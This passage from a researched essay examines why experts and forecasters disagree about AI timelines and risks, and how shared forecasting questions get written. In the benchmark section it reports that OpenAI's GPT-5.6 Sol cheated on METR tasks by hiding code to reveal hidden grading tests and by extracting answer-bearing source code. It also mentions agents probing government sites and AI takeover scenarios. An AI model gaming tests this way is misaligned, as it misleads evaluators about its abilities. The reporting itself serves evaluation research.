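In one such pair, LeCun argued that people overstate the catastrophic risks, because AI will develop gradually and countermeasures will keep up. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than anyone can build a perpetual motion machine. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. Their disagreement has three roots: a forecast (whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace), a causal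 question (whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable), and a factual question (whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance). Four other disagreements between them would disappear if they agreed on the forecast.

The comparison covered 9,182 pairs on existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. Causal claims made up 28.6% of the premises but 40.1% of the root disagreements, so speakers clashed over them disproportionately often.

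| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Existential risk: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

In both debates, the speakers disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar view after bringing opposed forecasters together. A debate about AI companions looked different because guests also disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but it was too small to establish that values and definitions mattered more than their share of the premises would suggest.

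Across all topics, guests stated 95% of their forecasts outright but left about a third of their causal claims unsaid. A reader who collects only the forecasts will therefore miss many of the beliefs the guests disagree about.

These figures come from the guests of a single podcast, who were chosen by its host and talk mostly about science and technology. Koçak and colleagues also adjusted their instructions to the models over many rounds on this material, so other researchers would have to adjust them again for different material. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. That result is reassuring, but an earlier round on the same summaries found more omissions, and repeated tests on the same material can make a method look better than it is. The shares in the table also depend on how the models matched and classified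 the clashes, which is harder than extracting the arguments.

The share for facts may also be low because the speakers often relied on different facts, not because they agreed about them. Two premises can clash only if they concern the same thing. LeCun cited the history of countermeasures and Yampolskiy cited the absence of bug-free software, and both can be right.

### Two causal models

The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared two weeks apart in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI companies automate their own research, which makes AI better at research, and the loop continues until AI is superintelligent and can overcome the remaining obstacles. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, says these obstacles include regulation, because a superintelligence could influence officials to cut red tape. Most of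 the reply's argument requires only that AI companies, the government and the military adopt AI early.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a longer chain, which Narayanan divides into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Language models are a method, a code editor built on them is a product, and people who use it to make simple apps are early adopters. Adaptation can require new laws and new ways of running organisations, which nobody can bring about alone. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

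The two models therefore differ on whether a sufficiently capable AI can remove the outside obstacles. The AI Futures Project calls the self-improvement loop its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who hardly mention it in their essay because they expect impacts to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly. They add that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, just as the disappointing release of GPT-5 shouldn't have persuaded anyone of it. In effect, they give most capability results a likelihood ratio of about 1, while a forecaster from the AI Futures Project would count the same results as strong evidence.

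The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite hospitals and courts, which still use decades-old statistical methods to predict sepsis or reoffending. The AI Futures Project argues that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, and that individual doctors and lawyers took up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI in risky domains has to learn slowly from real-world experience, as self-driving cars did over two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slowness reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and that this efficiency could improve.

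The two sides also cite different figures for how people use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI in some form, often to transcribe notes, but only about 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both sides accept that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but one takes this as a sign of unprecedented speed, while the other sees a count of curious people trying a free app, which is no evidence that their habits changed. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that each camp grows more certain of its interpretation as more evidence comes out.

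Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle ground is so hard to find because the assumptions, vocabulary, standards of evidence and predictions within a worldview support one another, so anyone who combines parts of different worldviews is likely to contradict herself. They say that members of the AI Futures Project keep asking them to describe 2035 or 2045 and consider their refusal a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to someone who already believes that the technology determines the outcome, whereas they believe that people and institutions will largely decide it.

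They are right that averaging two dates would be meaningless. But they exaggerate how much the parts depend on one another, and there are coherent positions in between. They concede that a reader can accept their arguments about the economy and reject those about safety, because the two sets hardly overlap. The economic sceptic in the RAND table can also expect AI to advance quickly inside companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly. And an AI might overcome some outside obstacles, such as a shortage of programmers, but not others, such as the length of a clinical trial.

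A deeper disagreement is whether AI risk can be given a meaningful probability at all. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such estimates have no sound basis, because there are no similar past cases and no precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project answers that the same is true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk even though the middle half of forecasters on Metaculus put its probability by 2050 anywhere from 16% to 40%. It also points out that in early 2020 some people dismissed a pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet shown that the new virus would spread worldwide. These replies show that officials can't wait for well-founded probabilities before they act, but they don't make the existing estimates more reliable. A common reference on AI risk can't consist of a number alone if one side rejects such numbers on principle.

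Narayanan and Kapoor's one testable prediction about capabilities is that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI beat champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results make the prediction look weaker, but they don't strictly contradict it, because giving to charity isn't obviously against the giver's interests.

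### What both teams affirmed

In July 2025 members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its eleven points depend on a definition of *strong AGI* as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would be far from normal.

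The teams agree on several policies, though they share no probability for anything. They want AI companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the companies' models, and governments to build up expertise. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably act as intended, that today's AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

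Events in 2026 have already tested some of the points about capabilities. Both teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, including all three versions of ARC-AGI. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this was, if anything, cautious. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks on their list, may never provide a clear test of the forecast. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that benchmarks measure the wrong thing and overstate AI's abilities, but these faults made AI look less capable than it was.

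The teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and this shared expectation looks less likely to hold. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI itself says the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). If even part of the collection is correct, the expectation has failed for mathematics more than two years early. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their argument about slow learning applies to sciences that need experiments, which mathematics does not.

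The teams also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. At the time, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project gave its Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which comes close to the joint definition, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This change in one side's forecast has ended, or nearly ended, the agreement.

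Other expectations are still unresolved. Both teams said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, and both expected people to be doing most jobs at the start of that year. These are weak tests of the two models, since both allow for either result over such a short period.

More usefully, Narayanan and Kapoor have said in advance what would count against their view. They grant that it has failed or is no longer useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself recursively. The two teams have no test as clear for the years before strong AGI, although they said they were working on measures that would show early which future is coming.

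### Older beliefs about technology

Some of these assumptions are much older than language models. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute is more about how technology develops over history than about AI. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, with a looser group of sceptics. In their account, the two groups disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological progress accelerates, continues steadily or levels off.

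The RAND list omits the question about time frames, yet different answers to it explain much of the quarrel over 2035 and 2045. Fisher and Severini observe that some sceptics offer rival long-range forecasts, while others reject long-range forecasting altogether. Acemoglu, for example, looked only ten years ahead when he estimated AI's effects. People who refuse to look further ahead cannot easily answer a survey question about the year AGI will arrive.

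On the shape of progress, Fisher and Severini describe a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the researcher Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil saw an exponential curve, which keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which flattens towards a ceiling. In the usual formula for an S-curve, the growth rate is

k × (1 − x/L)

where x is the current level, L the ceiling and k the initial rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%, and at 10% of the ceiling by only 10%. With noisy data, nobody can tell the two curves apart until the S-curve is well on its way up, so until then people choose between them on other grounds.

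Fisher and Severini's conclusion that science can't prove the answers to any of their questions seems too strong for the question of whether AI progress will level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. In the United States it is now about 92%. Although he had called his figure notional, it was specific enough to be checked and found wrong. Forecasters who expect AI progress to level off could likewise name a level and a date.

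Fisher and Severini also warn that a survey's results can depend on a hidden assumption. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls of experts. But only 31% of the people he and a colleague approached replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised themselves. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents already shared Kurzweil's outlook, in which case the median reflected that outlook but looked more respectable. The AI Impacts surveys draw on a much wider population, so the criticism applies less to them, though people who find the topic absurd may still not reply.

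*AI 2027* and the RAND study both largely assume that companies will keep investing in AI and improving it, so this assumption doesn't appear in a list of their disagreements. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds a similar belief in the US Senate's hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often described AI's development as unavoidable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause it were unfeasible. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). A pause at one company is far from the general halt that Blumenthal ruled out, but it shows that the pace of development depends partly on decisions that forecasters of AI capabilities may take for granted.

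## Writing questions that opposed groups accept

Two groups may disagree about how fast AI will spread through the economy without having a question they can both forecast. "Will AI spread quickly?" has no answer that both would accept, because an economist might call twenty years quick and an engineer might call it slow. Somebody has to turn the dispute into a question with a definite answer, and both groups have to agree beforehand that the answer will count as evidence in the dispute.

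### From a dispute to a question

Question writers choose a target, define it, name a data source, write the resolution criteria, decide who rules on doubtful cases, and test the wording on people who disagree. A LEAP survey question illustrates most of these steps. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of U.S. ride-hailing trips would use self-driving vehicles in 2027 and in 2030.

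This is a good target because Narayanan and Kapoor already argue with the AI Futures Project about what the slow progress of self-driving cars shows. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) looked for targets more systematically in *Forecasting AI Progress* by asking experts which questions were most worth forecasting. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of each other's answers between rounds. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

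LEAP counts only vehicles at Level 4 or above on a standard scale of automation. A Level 4 car needs no human intervention but may be restricted to certain places or conditions. In May 2025, Waymo was the only American ride-hailing company that offered trips in such cars. If the institute had required Level 5, where a car can drive anywhere a person can, the starting figure would have been zero. Because Level 4 allows restrictions, someone who doubts that AI can cope with unfamiliar roads could be wrong about this forecast and still reasonably keep that doubt.

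No official body counts these trips, so the institute made its own estimate. Waymo provided about 36,000 paid rides a day, or 0.27% of roughly 13.6 million ride-hailing trips. The institute will settle the question using credible reports, such as the companies' financial statements.

Forecasters can still go wrong when a question names its source. Chris Adams, a forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, found a named dataset helpful but sometimes misread how a metric in it was defined. The source can also change. Another LEAP question asked about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. Respondents saw a baseline of 2% from a working paper, but a later version implied about 4.1%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. That is nine times the original baseline but only about four times the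 revised one, so anyone who scaled up from the baseline might have answered quite differently a few months later.

The resolution criteria have to cover what happens if the source fails. For its question about the highest score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the institute planned for three cases. If Epoch AI changed the problems, the institute would pay for a test on the original set. If nobody had published scores in the final year, perhaps because models already solved over 90% of the problems, outside experts would help settle the answer. If a model had seen the problems in training, the institute could adjust or disqualify its score. It's hard to foresee everything that could go wrong with a test over five years. Another LEAP question relied partly on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark in which OpenAI later found faulty tests.

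Someone has to judge doubtful cases, and people may reject the judge even if they accept the rest of the question. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the creator of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* proposed to settle it by the consensus of "industry experts". One commenter wanted to bet on something like this but refused those terms because he thought industry experts were biased. LEAP usually leaves the decision to a group of at least three specialists from outside its panel. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the institute still chooses the specialists.

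Lastly, writers need to test the wording on people other than themselves. The third wave of LEAP included a question about what percentage of school instruction time pupils would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. The institute had vetted the question extensively, but forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways, and the institute had to drop the results. An easy precaution would be to invent a few outcomes and ask people from each camp how the question should resolve in each. People who disagree about an imaginary case will probably disagree about a real one, when they also have a forecast to defend.

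### How wording moves the answers

The way a question defines an event can change the forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour. In a later survey, both dates were earlier and the gap between them had shrunk from 69 years to 56.

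This result is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job too, so full automation should come no later than the first milestone. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition only requires that somebody *could* build the machines. Perhaps many respondents also assumed that deployment was required, and pictured real workplaces when they read about occupations.

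Framing can also move the medians when the definition stays the same, by 10 to 15 years according to Sarma and colleagues. For example, a survey can name a probability and ask for the year, or name a year and ask for the probability. Few people have a settled view about the 2040s, and many probably form one when they see the question, so their answers to the two versions may not match. If a survey of economists used one version and a survey of engineers used the other, the two groups could appear to be a decade apart without disagreeing. A comparison between communities therefore needs the same wording for both, and ideally a second wording to check whether the difference remains.

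### Four tests for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus has a well-known question about when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The system must pass four tests, all of which Metaculus considers easy for a typical college-educated person:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chat with people and machines and try to tell them apart;
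- at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret;
- a score in the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play.

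One "unified" system has to do all this. Metaculus added this requirement to exclude a set of specialised programs merely joined together. In his published notes, the researcher Andy Matuschak quotes Metaculus's explanation that the system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met three of the four criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. His claim is open to dispute because it relies on three different models, he himself called the Turing test a weak one, and outsiders can't count the SAT exams in GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. Newer models may well pass all three tests, but the condition about training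 data would still be hard to check, and hardly anyone who follows the question for news about AGI cares about that condition.

The Turing test causes the most trouble. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four criteria, because only it has opponents who try to make the system fail. Its difficulty depends on the judges, and Metaculus's administrators had to work out from transcripts of old contests what sort of test the criterion implied. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that Shieber proposed five principles for prizes of this kind and found that the Loebner Prize didn't satisfy them all. His principles include criteria that don't depend on who else enters, results that the public can inspect, and judges who apply the spirit of the rules rather than the letter. The last would worry many forecasters, since such a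 judge can reach a decision that people who relied on the exact wording didn't expect.

Suppose a company releases a system that does most office work, but nobody tests it on the 1984 Atari game that the question requires. The question stays open even though the thing people cared about has happened. Or suppose researchers train a system to pass all four tests, but it turns out to be useless in a job. The question then resolves and the sceptics' forecast is wrong, but the result doesn't refute their argument.

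The criteria also change what forecasters need to know. When someone opened Manifold's market on weak AGI, the Metaculus community expected the system on 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the "unified system" clause, which was sensible and didn't require a view on how capable AI would be in general. Metaculus's harder question, about the first "general" system, may have the same weakness. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that it was, though the market was too small for this figure to mean much.

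### LEAP's panel and its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025, partly because earlier surveys had used questions that nobody could settle. It recruited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, drawing them from four communities. By the end of the third wave, 339 had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

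The institute asked the people it invited to suggest others, and prompted them to name two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is a simple way to reach outside one's own circle, but the respondents still differed from the people invited. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of the respondents. The institute used weights to correct for both differences, and its main results hardly changed. Weights can't correct for an opinion that makes people decline the invitation if that opinion is unrelated to age, employer or any other recorded trait.

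The questions come from research papers, policy reports, forecasting platforms, public writing by leading figures in AI, the institute's earlier work, an academic advisory board and the respondents themselves. Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of fast timelines, is an adviser and a co-author of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, so he can object to a question before anyone answers it.

Respondents also supply material for new questions. In the first wave, the institute asked them to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, then sorted the answers into a list that included made-up information, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, it asked what share of the expert panel would still consider each a serious limitation at the end of 2030. It used the same method for the barriers to adoption. A sceptic can then find her objection among the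 forecasting questions, in terms close to her own, and others can say how long they expect it to hold.

LEAP was planned as a monthly survey of five or six questions, running for at least three years and repeating some questions annually. It has been a little slower than planned, reaching its eighth wave in the spring of 2026. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

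LEAP prefers to settle questions with published data or independent research. If neither exists, it asks its panel on the resolution date for a best estimate of the true value. In future, it may also score people by comparing their answers with other people's, for questions whose true answer nobody can observe.

A broad question may need the panel to judge its outcome, and one such question caused a dispute in 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description as the best match at that time. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's paper and announcement at first reported as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

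The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that these are different things. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So 36% is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. If another expert with the same beliefs about the panel answered 23%, we could infer that they give rapid progress itself a chance of only about 4%.

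Probably few respondents did any such calculation. The descriptions take up more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question. We can't tell which question the others thought they were answering, so the 23% isn't much use as a measure of what experts believe.

The institute corrected its text but defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which description fits, so a direct question about progress could not be scored. Ezra Karger added that a stubborn expert who would call any future "rapid" can still make an honest forecast of what his colleagues will say. titotal accepted the point about scoring and suggested asking two or three questions instead of one: how likely rapid progress is, what the panel will say, and perhaps how much of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Nobody could score the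 first answer, but readers would know what it meant. Asking the questions separately seems clearly better, and it would take each respondent only a few minutes.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also complained that the *slow* description already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, more than a year after the date in the description. Someone who expects less progress than the description includes still has to choose "slow", and the label might lead others to think that such robots are the least they should expect.

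The panel's composition also matters more when the panel acts as judge. Under the question's terms, the panel would have roughly the composition it had at the time, when 10% of its members were economists, but economists made up 20% of the 339 experts who had taken part by the third wave. This may not change the verdict, since LEAP has found only small differences between its expert groups, but fixing the shares in advance would be safer.

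### When the scoring rule decides

Much can depend on the rules behind a benchmark score, as two cases from 2026 show, even though benchmarks look like an easier basis for shared questions because an outside organisation runs the test and publishes the score.

METR measures a task's length by averaging the times of the people who completed it, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method. A model's time horizon therefore does not measure how long the model can keep running.

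When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its program. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies the results to an invented question, whether that horizon is longer than 24 hours.

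| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Longer than 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model is about level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard rule, which doesn't count cheating as success. If cheating does count, the model can do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

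Counting the attempts as failures makes sense for a company that needs working software, because a program that passes the tests without working is useless to it. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so this rule may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill that worries people who study AI risk, but the length of the task was supposed to measure a different skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so although this option sounds neutral, it produced an interval that runs to more than five years of full-time work.

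METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. It thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Anyone who uses METR's figures to settle the LEAP questions on time horizons therefore also adopts its rule on cheating, and should say so in the criteria. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.

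The second case is ARC-AGI-3, the test with interactive puzzles. A model plays the puzzles through a *harness*, a program that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In July 2026 OpenAI complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because its own products do.

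The same difference explains the two scores for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's memory features. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard one.

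ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so it is the fair way to compare them. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness better shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. As a result, "Will any AI score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" now has two correct answers, one for each harness, and a forecaster who wrote the question in the spring would have had little reason to mention harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists the harness used for each result.

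Many readers saw only a comparison that mixed the two, with 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published this comparison itself, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement in a few months, and someone who thinks progress has stalled can't dismiss it as an effect of the harness.

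The comparison with people is just as easy to get wrong. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the puzzles, but the score also depends on how few moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Next to 100%, a score of 62.7% looks like a failure to match people, and next to 48% it looks like a success. (The public puzzles are also a different set from the ones behind the 62.7%, so even the second comparison is rough.)

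ARC Prize did prepare for a high score in one important way, by saying when it launched the test that a perfect result wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. It repeated this in September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had reached the top of the scale. ARC Prize also admitted that it had been wrong to expect AI to keep needing more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

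### Precise or important

A question writer could avoid most of these disputes with a very precise question, such as one that names the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle set, the harness, a threshold and a date. Everyone would agree on the answer, but neither result would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds about the economy. Every group cares about the broader question of whether AI will match human workers. But as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* observes, people can dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

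Each detail added to a question removes a possible dispute but also leaves out some of what the question was meant to cover. A question about the spread of AI can become one about self-driving taxis, and then one about Level 4 taxis in the United States. Each step is defensible, but people in different groups will stop caring about the question at different points.

One response is to ask several narrow questions about the same broad subject. LEAP covers inputs (such as investment and electricity), capabilities, adoption, effects on society, and whole scenarios. An engineer might learn most from the questions on capabilities and an economist from those on adoption, and each can see what the other expects. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute designed around one disputed mechanism, the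 possibility that AI will speed up its own development. A set of narrow questions can show where in a causal chain two groups disagree, which a single date for AGI cannot. The set works best if each group can identify at least one question whose answer would count against its own view. Researchers can measure this by asking people how much a given answer would change their views.

Another response is to keep the question broad and have people judge the outcome at the end, as LEAP does with its AGI question. This keeps the subject that everyone cares about, but respondents then have to forecast how the judges will decide as well as how the technology will develop. A good compromise is to ask a broad question without scoring it, alongside narrow questions that are scored.

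The trade-off between precision and importance hardly affects questions about human extinction, because the event is precise and everybody cares about it. Yet Narayanan, who advises LEAP and calls it extremely valuable, won't accept probabilities of extinction from AI as a guide to policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, he and Kapoor argue that every way of justifying a probability requires both sides to share some basic assumptions about the world. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's guess doesn't provide one. Rewording the question wouldn't meet this objection. Narayanan still helps write the questions about taxis, working hours and benchmark scores, which the objection doesn't rule out.

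## What happens when opposed forecasters work together

Forecasters who accept the same question can still give very different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought such people together to see whether they would change one another's minds. The first time was in its persuasion tournament, the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They forecast in several stages, discussed their forecasts with one another, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments.

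After months of debate, neither group had persuaded the other much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, which need not kill everyone, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear war and biological threats, but by a much smaller margin.

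Some readers blamed the tournament itself. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another commentator, Damien Laird, wrote that team discussion faded as the months went on. The institute designed its second study to test these explanations. It had fewer participants, gave each of them more time, and covered only AI.

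### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

The second study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it in December 2025. The 11 sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

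Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each.

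| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Participants who raised their forecast | 5 (and one who corrected a typing error) | 0 |
| Participants who lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

The debate explains little of the concerned group's five-point drop toward the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited policy responses, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A few credited the discussions. One went from 65% to 55% after the forum made it seem more likely that AI could take over without promptly killing everyone. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, all by tiny amounts.

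The two groups also disagreed about catastrophes that some people might survive. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median forecast rose to 1%, but the concerned group's rose to 32%.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues organise their findings around four hypotheses about why the groups disagree. The first is that the groups hadn't engaged enough, the participants weren't good enough, or neither side had understood the other.

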